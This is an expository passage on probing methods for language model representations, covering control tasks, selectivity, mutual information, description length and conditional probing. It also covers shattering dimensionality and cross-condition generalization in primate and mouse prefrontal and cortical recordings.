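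If the two most common control tags were each assigned to a tenth of the vocabulary, the hyperplane would have to separate about 8,800 randomly labelled types, more than four times the limit. Separating them is even harder because each type's activation varies with context. A linear probe on ELMo1 therefore could not memorize the whole vocabulary.

A probe that learned only the labels of common words could still get 71.2% of the tokens right while failing on most of the vocabulary, because accuracy is measured per token and most types are rare. According to Zhang and Bowman, only about 1,000 types in the corpus occur between 100 and 1,000 times. At most 950 others can occur more than 1,000 times, since the training set has 950,028 tokens. Fewer than one type in twenty therefore occurs at least 100 times.

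The MLPs had far more capacity. Voita and Titov trained MLP-2 probes on the control task and reported accuracy on a separate test set. On ELMo's character-based layer, where every occurrence of a word has the same activation, control accuracy was 96.3%, which must be close to the ceiling. The same kind of probe reached 93.7% on the real task at this layer, so its selectivity was negative. In ELMo1, where a word's activation varies with context, control accuracy fell to 91.9%.

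### Limiting what a probe can memorize

Hewitt and Liang tried five ways to regularize the probes (restrict what they could learn) and looked for settings that lowered accuracy on the control task but not on the real task.

Using fewer hidden units or a lower rank worked well for part of speech. With ten hidden units instead of 1,000, MLP-1 still scored 97.2% on the real task, while its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, so its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. The corresponding restriction for a linear probe limits its weight matrix to rank 10, so the probe first reduces the activation to ten weighted sums and then computes all 45 tag scores from those. This probe scored 97.0% on the real task and 64.0% on the control task, for a selectivity of 33.0, the highest in the study. Ten directions in the 1,024-dimensional activation space were therefore enough for nearly all the accuracy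 of the full linear probe.

These two restricted probes each have about 10,700 weights. The MLP's real accuracy was 0.2 points higher than the linear probe's and its control accuracy was 16.6 points higher, so its extra capacity to memorize came from its nonlinear hidden units rather than from more weights. One passage of the paper gives this MLP 45 hidden units instead of ten. If that is the correct number, the full linear probe is a fairer comparison because it has a similar number of weights, and the MLP's control accuracy is still 9.4 points higher.

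Training on less data (4,000 or 400 sentences) also made part-of-speech probes more selective. Hewitt and Liang had expected this because a general rule should take fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary labels. But a smaller training set contains fewer word types, which lowers the highest accuracy a probe can reach on the control task. Some of the gain in selectivity therefore comes from unseen words rather than a reduced capacity to memorize. For dependency edges, training on less data greatly reduced accuracy on the real task.

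**Weight decay** penalizes large weights. The right penalty gave high accuracy and better selectivity, especially for dependency edges, where it raised the selectivity of MLP-1 from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy on the real task from 92.3% to 90.5%. Hewitt and Liang found no obvious way to know the right penalty in advance.

Early stopping, which cut training from 100,000 steps to as few as 1,500, had little effect on part-of-speech tagging but made the MLP probes for dependency edges more selective.

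**Dropout** was the most popular method in probing studies at the time. It sets a random share of the inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step. It did not consistently make MLPs more selective. With a dropout rate of 0.4, MLP-2's selectivity on part of speech fell from 4.2 to 3.4, because its control accuracy rose more than its real accuracy. This is probably because dropout discourages a probe from relying on peculiarities of individual training examples. A word has the same control label every time it occurs, so a probe that overfits less to individual examples can learn these labels better.

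Dropout worked much better for the simpler probes. It raised the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 and the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7, and it also made the bilinear probe more accurate on the real task. Hewitt and Liang write that the settings they chose with the help of control tasks were considerably more selective than dropout in all cases, but their results for the bilinear probe contradict this. The small amount of weight decay they chose for it gave a selectivity of only 7.9, though it was slightly more accurate than dropout on the real task, at 91.0% against 90.4%.

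Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes with default settings have much more capacity than they need. They also conclude that a bilinear probe cannot access some of ELMo's information about syntax, since the most accurate probes for dependency edges were MLPs even after tuning for selectivity. The results from the tuned probes support this second conclusion only modestly. MLP-2 beat the bilinear probe by 1.8 points, down from 4.9 points with default settings, and MLP-1 fell slightly behind the bilinear probe.

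Control scores also depend on the model, the tags and the data. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) used an MLP probe on the language model RoBERTa, with 17 tags and a different corpus, and found 96% accuracy on the real task and 63% on the control task. This selectivity of 33 points matches that of Hewitt and Liang's best linear probe, but the two probes may still differ in capacity.

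### Which layer represents part of speech better?

Several earlier studies had found that probes predict part of speech more accurately from ELMo1 than from ELMo's second LSTM layer, ELMo2. This could mean that ELMo1 represents part of speech better. But ELMo1 is also closer to the input, so word identity may be easier to decode from it, and a probe could use word identity to predict part of speech.

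Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers using both tasks. They added a third set of activations, Proj0, by feeding ELMo's character-based word vectors into an LSTM with random weights. Each cell below shows real accuracy minus control accuracy, with the control figures worked out from the published accuracies and selectivities:

| Task and probe | Proj0 | ELMo1 | ELMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 96.3 − 75.7 = 20.6 | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 | 96.6 − 65.2 = 31.4 |
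| Part of speech, MLP-1 | 97.1 − 95.5 = 1.6 | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 | 97.0 − 88.2 = 8.8 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 79.9 − 84.2 = −4.3 | 89.7 − 83.0 = 6.7 | 84.5 − 78.3 = 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, MLP-1 | 86.5 − 95.5 = −9.0 | 92.5 − 93.5 = −1.0 | 89.5 − 88.1 = 1.4 |

The dependency results for ELMo1 differ slightly from the earlier ones, although the settings are nominally the same.

On part of speech, the linear probe is 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo2 than on ELMo1 but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang propose that probes on ELMo1 may be slightly more accurate because they can access word identity more easily. They describe ELMo2's advantage in selectivity as consistent across all probes, but the bilinear probe is an exception, since its accuracy on the real task fell slightly more than its control accuracy from ELMo1 to ELMo2. For every probe and both tasks, control accuracy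 is highest on Proj0, lower on ELMo1 and lowest on ELMo2, which suggests that word identity becomes harder to read as a trained network processes the sentence. Voita and Titov found a similar decline in control accuracy with MLP-2, from 91.9% on ELMo1 to 89.4% on ELMo2.

This doesn't establish which layer represents part of speech better. Hewitt writes in his blog post that the result is consistent with the word-identity explanation but does not confirm it, and "merely reopens the question". With an MLP probe, it is uncertain even which layer scores higher. When Voita and Titov changed only the random seed, which sets the probe's initial weights, ELMo1 went from scoring higher than the other layer (97.48% against 97.31%) to scoring lower (97.38% against 97.48%).

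Control tasks reveal a difference between ELMo2 and the untrained LSTM (Proj0) that accuracy alone does not show. On part of speech, MLP-1 scored 97.1% on Proj0 and 97.0% on ELMo2, which gives no sign that ELMo's training on context helped this probe. But its control accuracy was 7.3 points lower on ELMo2, and the linear probe's was 10.5 points lower. Probes on ELMo2 therefore matched the accuracy of those on Proj0 with less access to word identity. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the ELMo2 probes must rely on properties that emerged during ELMo's training.

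That conclusion is plausible, but lower control accuracy does not show that the real-task probe ignored word identity. The linear probe on ELMo2 still learned the random tags of about two thirds of the tokens, so it could still use the identities of many common words. Proj0 was also partly trained, because its word vectors came from the trained ELMo and could carry information about spelling and word endings. This may partly explain why it scored higher than the untrained LSTMs in Zhang and Bowman's study, whose word vectors were random.

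## Information-theoretic objections to control tasks

Hewitt and Liang recommend probes that do well on the real task but memorize little. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should instead use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They see no difference between a probe learning a task and the activations encoding the answer. Much of the dispute is about what it means for an activation to encode more or less information.

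### Mutual information and the best probe

Pimentel and colleagues answer this with mutual information. The entropy of a label T is the average uncertainty about it, measured in bits:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Two equally likely labels have an entropy of one bit, and four have an entropy of two bits. H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the activation R. The mutual information is the difference:

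I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

This definition assumes an ideal reader who knows the true probability of every label given every activation. A real probe only estimates these probabilities, so its expected loss on new data, in bits per label, cannot be lower than H(T | R). Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound. If an MLP has a lower loss than a linear probe, the linear probe underestimates the information by at least the difference.

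The same definition has an awkward consequence. According to the data-processing inequality, no function of a sentence S can contain more information about a label than the sentence itself:

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain any information that the sentence lacks. If different sentences always produce different activations, we could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so both contain the same information. Pimentel and colleagues make this assumption about BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once. They conclude that, under their definition, looking for syntax in its activations is "nonsensical", because we know the answer in advance. A perfect probe would measure a property of language rather than of BERT, namely how far a sentence determines the parts of speech of its words.

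Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a similar assumption for decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. For any two different prompts, the distance between their final activations is a real-analytic function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialization has probability zero of choosing. Some weights give the two prompts different activations, so the function is not zero everywhere. Gradient descent preserves the result. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair that shared an activation. Their algorithm, which tries candidate tokens one position at a time, recovered 20-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's activations in 28 seconds on average.

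Because the theorem also covers untrained networks, mutual information is the same for a trained transformer and a randomly initialized one, whatever property of the input is tested. It does not measure how hard it is to compute the input from the activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the activations have only one correct inverse, and that the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently.

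### Lookup tables and control functions

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks themselves. A lookup table can solve one without any learned weights, by storing the label of each word type in the training data and guessing the most common label for new words. In their view, control tasks strip out the ambiguity of real language. They add that selectivity penalizes memorization, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

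Hewitt and Liang wanted a task that a probe could solve only by memorizing, so the lookup table is not a design mistake. But it makes the difference between the two scores harder to interpret. Context helps with the real task and is irrelevant to the control task, so the difference reflects more than the probe's capacity to memorize.

As an alternative, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which leave the labels alone and remove information from the activations. Their control function c replaces each activation with a fixed vector for its word, which discards the context. The gain is the information lost in this step:

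G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

They estimated the gain for part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages, using multilingual BERT and MLP probes. The fixed vectors came from fastText, a method that gives each word a single vector whatever its context. Four of the languages show the range of results, in bits per word:

| Language | Entropy of the tags | Remaining with BERT | Remaining with fastText | Estimated gain |
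|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The estimated gain was positive in only five languages. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, it was positive in all eleven but never exceeded about 12% of the entropy. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that word identity alone determines most parts of speech, so tagging is a poor test of what BERT adds.

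The data-processing inequality rules out negative gains, so these estimates cannot be the true values. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to probes that could not learn well enough from a finite training set. Their experiment therefore also measured how easily a probe could extract the information. They acknowledge that BERT may make syntax easier to extract and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

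Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between an informative representation and a probe that has learned the task. They write the probe's loss as H(T) − I(T; R) plus an error term measuring how far its predictions are from the true probabilities. A low loss can therefore come from informative activations or from a small error. This is correct but does not answer Pimentel and colleagues, because the error cannot be negative, so the probe's expected loss cannot fall below H(T | R) however well it learns the task.

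Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways to choose a probe. They assume in their derivation that the random labels are independent of the activation. This is true when each example gets its own random label, but not when each word type does, because the activation identifies the word and the word determines the label. They tested more than 10,000 probe settings and report that the two criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16.

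### Turning learning effort into bits

Voita and Titov use description length to measure how easy it is to extract labels from activations. Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, and Bob has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels.

In their online code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on a probe, its initial weights and a training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels without using the probe, which takes log₂ K bits per label if there are K classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels. Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, where a label with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has the full set.

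In an invented example, Alice sends 80 labels with four possible tags. For simplicity, the probe gives the same probability to every correct label in a block:

| Labels sent | Real task: probability of correct label | Bits | Control task: probability of correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.25 (no probe yet) | 20.0 | 0.25 (no probe yet) | 20.0 |
| 11–20 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.25 | 20.0 |
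| 21–40 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 0.5 | 20.0 |
| 41–80 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 12.9 |
| Total | | 42.5 | | 72.9 |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 160 bits. After training on all 80 examples, the probe might be equally accurate on both tasks, but the control task's code is longer because the probe needed more examples to learn that task.

Voita and Titov applied this method to Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks, using the MLP-2 probe with its default settings. Layer 0 is ELMo's character-based layer, and code lengths are in thousands of bits:

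| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Real code | Control code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control task than on the real one, but the code for the control labels is about 1.7 times as long. At layer 1, the code takes about 0.1 bits per word for the real labels and about 0.54 for the control labels. Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that save fewer bits than they add. At layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers were left with 55 and 35 units for the real task, and 272 and 260 for the control task.

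Code length was also more stable than accuracy. It ranked ELMo's layers consistently across five random seeds, and at layer 0 it separated the real task from the control task in all ten probe settings. Code length also showed a larger advantage for trained networks than accuracy did. On another tagging dataset, replacing the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random ones reduced accuracy at layer 1 from 97.8% to 95.7%, but lengthened the online code from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

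ELMo's first contextual layer has the shorter code for the real task, but the second has higher selectivity. Subtracting the real task's code length from the control task's would also rank the second layer higher, with a difference of 602,000 bits compared with 419,000 for the first. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to correct for how easily a probe can memorize words. A short code for the real task does not show whether this correction is needed, because the probe may have learned quickly by using word identity.

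Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) add in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* that description length grows without limit as the dataset grows. Total description lengths are therefore comparable only for the same set of labels.

### Control accuracy on an untrained model

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that control accuracy depends heavily on the network. They compared linear and MLP probes with a prompting method that trains a set of vectors to place before the input. GPT-2 itself, with its weights frozen, then predicts the tag as the next token. They tested all three methods on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

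| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Random: real | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| MLP | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. This suggests that prompting is the method most prone to learning the task by itself. But on the random model, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which suggests the opposite.

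Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. If it did, each method should have learned the random labels about equally well from both models. Instead, control accuracy fell from one model to the other by 67 points for prompting, 24 for the MLP and 13 for the linear probe. Control accuracy can depend on the model even though the labels are arbitrary, because a model can make the words easier or harder to tell apart.

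Hewitt and Liang's control accuracies also varied with the activations, but in their experiments the partly untrained network had the highest, perhaps because it kept ELMo's trained word vectors. Selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation, so we can't use it to rank probes independently of the network.

Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the random GPT-2's activations still identify every word. The activations therefore contained the information needed for the control task, but the probes could not extract it as easily.

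### Information that a limited reader can use

Selectivity can be defended on the grounds that probing is about how easily information can be extracted, which is different from how much information there is. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The message in principle contains as much information as the original text, but a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting it adds no mutual information but makes the information usable.

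Their measure, V-information, restricts the reader to a family V of probes, such as all linear ones:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest expected loss that any probe in the family V can reach when predicting T from the activation R, and H_V(T) is the lowest expected loss without the activation. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(T) − H_V(T | R) is the ordinary mutual information between T and R.

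The four coloured shapes on a square show the difference between mutual information and usable information. If each is equally likely, their positions determine the XOR label completely, so the mutual information is one bit. A linear probe that classifies three corners correctly loses at least as much on the fourth as it gains on the others. The best linear probe gives both labels a probability of one half, so the usable information is zero. Adding the neuron for blue triangles makes XOR linearly separable and raises the usable information to one bit. A network can compute that neuron's activity from colour and shape, so the mutual information stays the same. More generally, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

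V-information limits the form of the probe but assumes unlimited data, whereas Pimentel and Cotterell limit the data. They concede that the earlier argument considered only unlimited data, where there would be no reason to use a pretrained network. Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, is the reduction in loss that a probe achieves after seeing a given number of examples. This measure can be negative, and processing the input can increase it. With very few examples, probes on BERT's activations overfitted, and their predictions of English dependency labels were worse than predictions made without the activations, while fastText's vectors still helped.

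### Conditional probing

Usable information also suggests a more direct way to deal with word identity. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure what an activation adds to a baseline B, such as the word's vector before the network adds any context. They train one probe on the baseline and the activation side by side, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activation:

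conditional performance = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

The more common method trains separate probes on R and B and subtracts their scores. This can be misleading if a layer stores only the grammatical information that word identity does not determine. Most words are unambiguous, so the layer would score below the baseline even though it contains new information. Conditional probing gives the first probe both R and B, so the layer is not penalized for omitting information that B already provides.

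Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to re-examine which ELMo layer better represents part of speech. With the usual subtraction, the first contextual layer had 0.20 bits more usable information than the word vectors, and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. This halved the first layer's lead, which supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that easier access to word identity explained part of the difference. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information not already available in the word vectors also lasted into deeper layers than the usual subtraction had suggested.

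The result depends on what the probe can extract from the baseline, and a linear probe may miss some of the word information in B. If a later layer rearranges that information so that a linear probe can use it, conditional probing counts it as new, even if the layer has used no context. A positive score therefore means that the layer makes some information newly usable by the probe, but that information need not be about the rest of the sentence.

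### Which objections apply to linear probes

The argument for using the best probe does not justify choosing a higher-scoring MLP if the question is what a linear reader can use. It still applies among linear probes, because V-information for the linear family depends on the best linear probe. Limiting the probe to ten directions to raise its selectivity, as Hewitt and Liang did, therefore makes sense only if the hypothesis is that ten directions are enough.

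Restricting probes to the linear family also needs a justification. Pimentel and Cotterell call such restrictions arbitrary, and Hewitt and colleagues agree that the reasons for choosing a family must come from outside the theory. In neuroscience, one such reason is that a single downstream neuron could compute the same weighted sum as a linear probe.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) show in *Pareto Probing* that preferring simple probes is not enough by itself. They trained linear probes under varying limits on the size of the weight matrix. For part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, context-free word vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity. The simplest probes did best on an encoding with a separate vector for each word. This encoding had some advantage because its vectors were trained together with the probe, but fastText's vectors were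 fixed and also beat BERT. The researchers accept that maximizing accuracy alone reveals nothing about representations. They recommend reporting accuracy across a range of complexities and using harder tasks, such as full dependency parsing, on which BERT clearly outperformed fastText in English.

The lookup-table objection still partly applies to linear probes. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had too few dimensions to store a table for the whole vocabulary. But if every word has its own coordinate, a linear probe is a lookup table, with one weight for each combination of word and tag. Ordinary activations can approximate this when a study uses few word types relative to the network's width, in which case using a linear probe does little to prevent memorization.

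Control accuracy also still depends on the representation, since the linear probe's control accuracy fell on the random GPT-2 too. Keeping some word types out of training tests for memorization more directly, because a lookup table has no entries for them.

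## Shattering dimensionality in neural recordings

Language researchers treat a probe's ability to learn arbitrary labels as a drawback. Neuroscientists became interested in such labels while trying to explain the seemingly disorderly responses of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions. One neuron, for example, responded mostly to two of four objects, but only in one of two memory tasks and only when a particular other object had come first.

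### Mixed selectivity

A neuron has pure selectivity if its average response depends on one task variable, and mixed selectivity if it depends on several. Mixed selectivity is linear if the effects of the variables add up. Suppose a neuron fires 5 times per second for a red circle, 8 for a red triangle and 7 for a blue circle. If its selectivity is linear, it fires 10 times per second for a blue triangle. Any other rate would mean its selectivity is nonlinear.

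If all the neurons have pure or linear mixed selectivity, the average responses to the four shapes form a parallelogram. As with the square, a linear decoder can't separate the XOR groups, however many of these neurons it reads. It needs some neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity, such as the one that responds only to blue triangles.

### Counting the classifications a readout can perform

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three. In one task the monkeys had to recognize the sequence when they saw it again, and in the other they had to look at the two objects in the right order. The possible sequences and the two tasks give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

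The researchers trained linear classifiers to give the same answer on every trial of a condition, with the answers assigned arbitrarily to conditions. They used held-out trials to estimate N_c, the number of the 2^24 possible labellings that a classifier could implement, and defined the dimensionality as

d = log₂ N_c

After the monkeys had seen both objects, d reached its maximum of 24, so a linear readout could implement all of the roughly 16.8 million labellings. For simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise, d stayed below 8, which corresponds to fewer than 256 labellings.

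The estimate grew with the number of neurons and levelled off near the maximum. To go beyond 237 neurons, Rigotti and colleagues created artificial ones by swapping the objects that a recorded neuron responded to. Swapping objects cannot turn linear selectivity into nonlinear selectivity, and they checked that the procedure did not add artificial dimensions.

Below its maximum, d does not count spatial dimensions. The eight corners of a noiseless cube have 104 linearly separable labellings, so d would be 6.7, although the cube is three-dimensional. Rigotti and colleagues state the relation between separable labellings and dimensionality only for a large number of inputs. The maximum is easier to interpret, because d equals the number of conditions only if a linear readout can implement every labelling.

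They also found that a decoder can recover a variable even when no single neuron's average response depends on it. They added noise to each neuron's responses so that its average was the same in both memory tasks, but kept the differences between individual conditions. At the start of a trial, a decoder could no longer identify the task, but its accuracy rose as the monkey saw more objects.

The number of conditions can explain this rise. If every neuron has the same average in both tasks, so does every weighted sum of neurons, and no hyperplane can separate all the conditions of one task from all those of the other. But a hyperplane may misclassify only one condition. If we ignore noise, the highest possible accuracy is 1/2 with two conditions, 7/8 with the eight conditions that exist after the first object, and 23/24 after the second. A decoder can therefore be highly accurate without relying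 on any neuron tuned to the variable in the usual sense.

Dimensionality was also related to behaviour. In the task that required the monkeys to look at the objects in order, d was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on errors. A decoder could identify both objects as well on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. The difference in d persisted when the researchers removed the linear part of each neuron's selectivity, and almost disappeared when they removed the nonlinear part.

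Rigotti and colleagues propose that nonlinear mixed selectivity helps produce correct responses. Their evidence is correlational, however, and they mention that factors outside the experimenters' control may make nonlinear responses more variable on error trials. For example, a distraction could lower both dimensionality and performance.

In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Stefano Fusi, one of the researchers, describes the benefit of high dimensionality: "You don't have to relearn every time you switch to a different task." A new task still requires new readout weights, but the neural activity they are applied to can stay the same.

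### Averaging accuracy over 35 dichotomies

Learning theorists say that a classifier shatters a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, use the term shattering dimensionality (SD). Their introduction describes it as the number of ways in which a linear decoder can separate the conditions, much like Rigotti's measure. But the quantity they report is the decoder's mean accuracy on held-out trials over all balanced dichotomies. For eight conditions, there are 35:

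SD = (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_35) / 35

Here A_i is the accuracy for dichotomy i. An SD of 0.5 means chance performance, and an SD of 1 means the decoder separates every balanced dichotomy perfectly.

The monkeys in this experiment saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a reward for two of the images. The rules came in two sets, called contexts, and the correct action for every image in one context was reversed in the other. The context switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. After seeing that the rule for one image had changed, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch, so they had evidently learned that the rules changed together. The eight conditions combine context, action and value (whether a correct response earns a reward).

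Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and in two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. They analysed a 900-millisecond period around the appearance of the image, when the neurons could carry information only about the previous trial, and a later period when the monkey responded to the new image.

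| Area | SD before responses to the image | SD after the image appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 0.74 | 0.88 |

An SD of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the dichotomies are decodable. Suppose an area encodes only context, so that its activity forms two clusters of four conditions. A decoder can then classify context perfectly. In 16 other dichotomies, each group contains three conditions from one context and one from the other, so a decoder that recognizes only the context is right about three quarters of the conditions. In the remaining 18, context is no help. The result is

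SD = (1 + 16 × 0.75 + 18 × 0.5) / 35 ≈ 0.63

A single variable can therefore bring SD well above chance. With eight conditions at the corners of a noiseless cube, the decoder would separate seven dichotomies perfectly. A standard method such as a support vector machine, which looks for the hyperplane with the widest margin, would classify three quarters of the conditions correctly in 24 others and perform at chance on the last four. This gives an SD of about 0.77.

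Only the values after the image appeared are higher than this, so the earlier values could in principle come from a cube. To test this while accounting for noise, Bernardi and colleagues simulated conditions at the corners of a box, choosing the lengths of its sides to match how well decoders for context, value and action generalized in the real data. They ran the simulation 100 times for each area. In both periods, the real SD was higher than in every simulation, so the conditions must form a distorted version of the box.

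The researchers recorded few neurons at once, so they combined neurons from different sessions and generated trials by sampling each neuron's activity separately. This ignores correlated fluctuations between neurons, which could make some dichotomies harder or easier to decode in a real brain.

### Testing on conditions left out of training

If a decoder can read nearly every dichotomy, its success on context does not show that context is special. Bernardi and colleagues therefore also measured cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), a decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training. For each dichotomy, they trained the decoder on three conditions from each group, tested it on the remaining two, and averaged the accuracy over all 16 ways of choosing those two. They call a variable abstract if its CCGP is significantly higher than it would be for randomly placed conditions.

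The four coloured shapes illustrate the difference between CCGP and ordinary held-out accuracy. Suppose they form a square, except that one additional neuron has an activity of 0.5 for the blue triangle and 0 for the other shapes. With little noise, a decoder has the following accuracies:

| Property | Trained on all four shapes, tested on new trials | Trained on two shapes, tested on the other two |
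|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 100% |
| Shape | 100% | 100% |
| XOR | 100% | 0% |

In the last column, the training shapes differ only in colour or only in form. A colour decoder trained on circles also works for triangles, because red and blue differ along nearly the same direction for both shapes. But an XOR decoder trained on red shapes labels triangles "yes" and circles "no", which is wrong for both blue shapes. The additional neuron makes every balanced dichotomy decodable while the colour and shape decoders still generalize, so SD and CCGP can both be high.

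The monkeys' brain areas also combined high SD with high CCGP for several variables. Before responses to the image, most dichotomies were decodable in all three areas, but few were abstract. Context and value had the highest CCGP in all three areas, along with action in the two prefrontal areas. In the hippocampus, the previous action was decodable but not abstract.

After the image appeared, a decoder could read context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, before responses to the image, decoding accuracy was also about 90%, but CCGP was about 80%. The usual held-out test would not have distinguished these two cases.

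The brain may use a variable even when its CCGP is low. The monkeys had to combine context with the image to choose the right action, and they chose correctly about 90% of the time. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex may combine the two nonlinearly to make the decision. This would raise dimensionality and lower CCGP for context, but they recorded too few neurons to test it.

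They also report that CCGP for context fell significantly when the monkeys made mistakes, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not fall significantly. The evidence for this contrast is weak. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, CCGP fell by 6.9 percentage points and ordinary accuracy by 6.3, but the uncertainty for ordinary accuracy was three times as large. Ordinary accuracy was also lower on errors in the other two areas, with similarly large uncertainty. The results show that CCGP was related to behaviour, but not that ordinary accuracy was unrelated to it.

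### A network that learns two groupings of digits

In an artificial network, researchers know which variables the training required. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to classify images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8 by whether the digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. They then tested all 35 balanced dichotomies of the digits using the activity of the second hidden layer.

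The SD was 0.96, and decoding accuracy was close to 100% for every dichotomy. A decoder could, for example, separate 1, 4, 6 and 7 from 2, 3, 5 and 8, although training did not require this grouping. Only the two trained dichotomies had a CCGP significantly above that of randomly placed conditions.

This could happen without the network learning 35 categories, because the network only had to keep the eight digits distinct enough for a decoder to learn which digits belonged to each group.

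### High SD across the mouse cortex

*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured SD across the mouse cortex, using recordings of about 14,000 neurons in 43 regions. The mice were turning a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. Only three regions, all primary sensory areas, had neurons that fell into distinct groups by their responses. Neurons in the other regions had more diverse selectivity.

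Posani and colleagues define SD in a third way, as the share of dichotomies that a linear decoder can read with at least 65% accuracy. They began with 16 conditions, which combined the image's side and contrast, the side where images were currently more likely to appear, and whether the mouse was moving its whiskers. In each region, they merged conditions that a decoder could not tell apart, which left between 5 and 16. They then tested 200 random dichotomies of the remaining conditions. SD was about 0.9 or higher in almost every region.

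This result is less striking than it sounds. Merging removes the conditions that would be hardest to separate, so a region with five distinguishable conditions can have as high an SD as one with 16, even though its linear readouts can implement far fewer classifications. The threshold is also lenient. In a noiseless cube, a linear decoder can separate only 7 of the 35 dichotomies, but 31 would pass the threshold because the decoder gets three quarters of the conditions right in another 24. An SD near 0.9 by this definition is therefore compatible with a factorized arrangement, in which each variable has its own direction.

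Another measure of dimensionality gave a different picture. The participation ratio measures how evenly activity varies across directions:

PR = (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one principal direction, and PR equals n if the variance is spread evenly over n directions. PR rose from sensory to cognitive regions, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while SD showed no such difference. PR and SD can diverge because directions with small variance hardly affect PR, but a decoder can still use them if noise is low.

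The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. Its new title has "highly separable" in place of "always high-dimensional".

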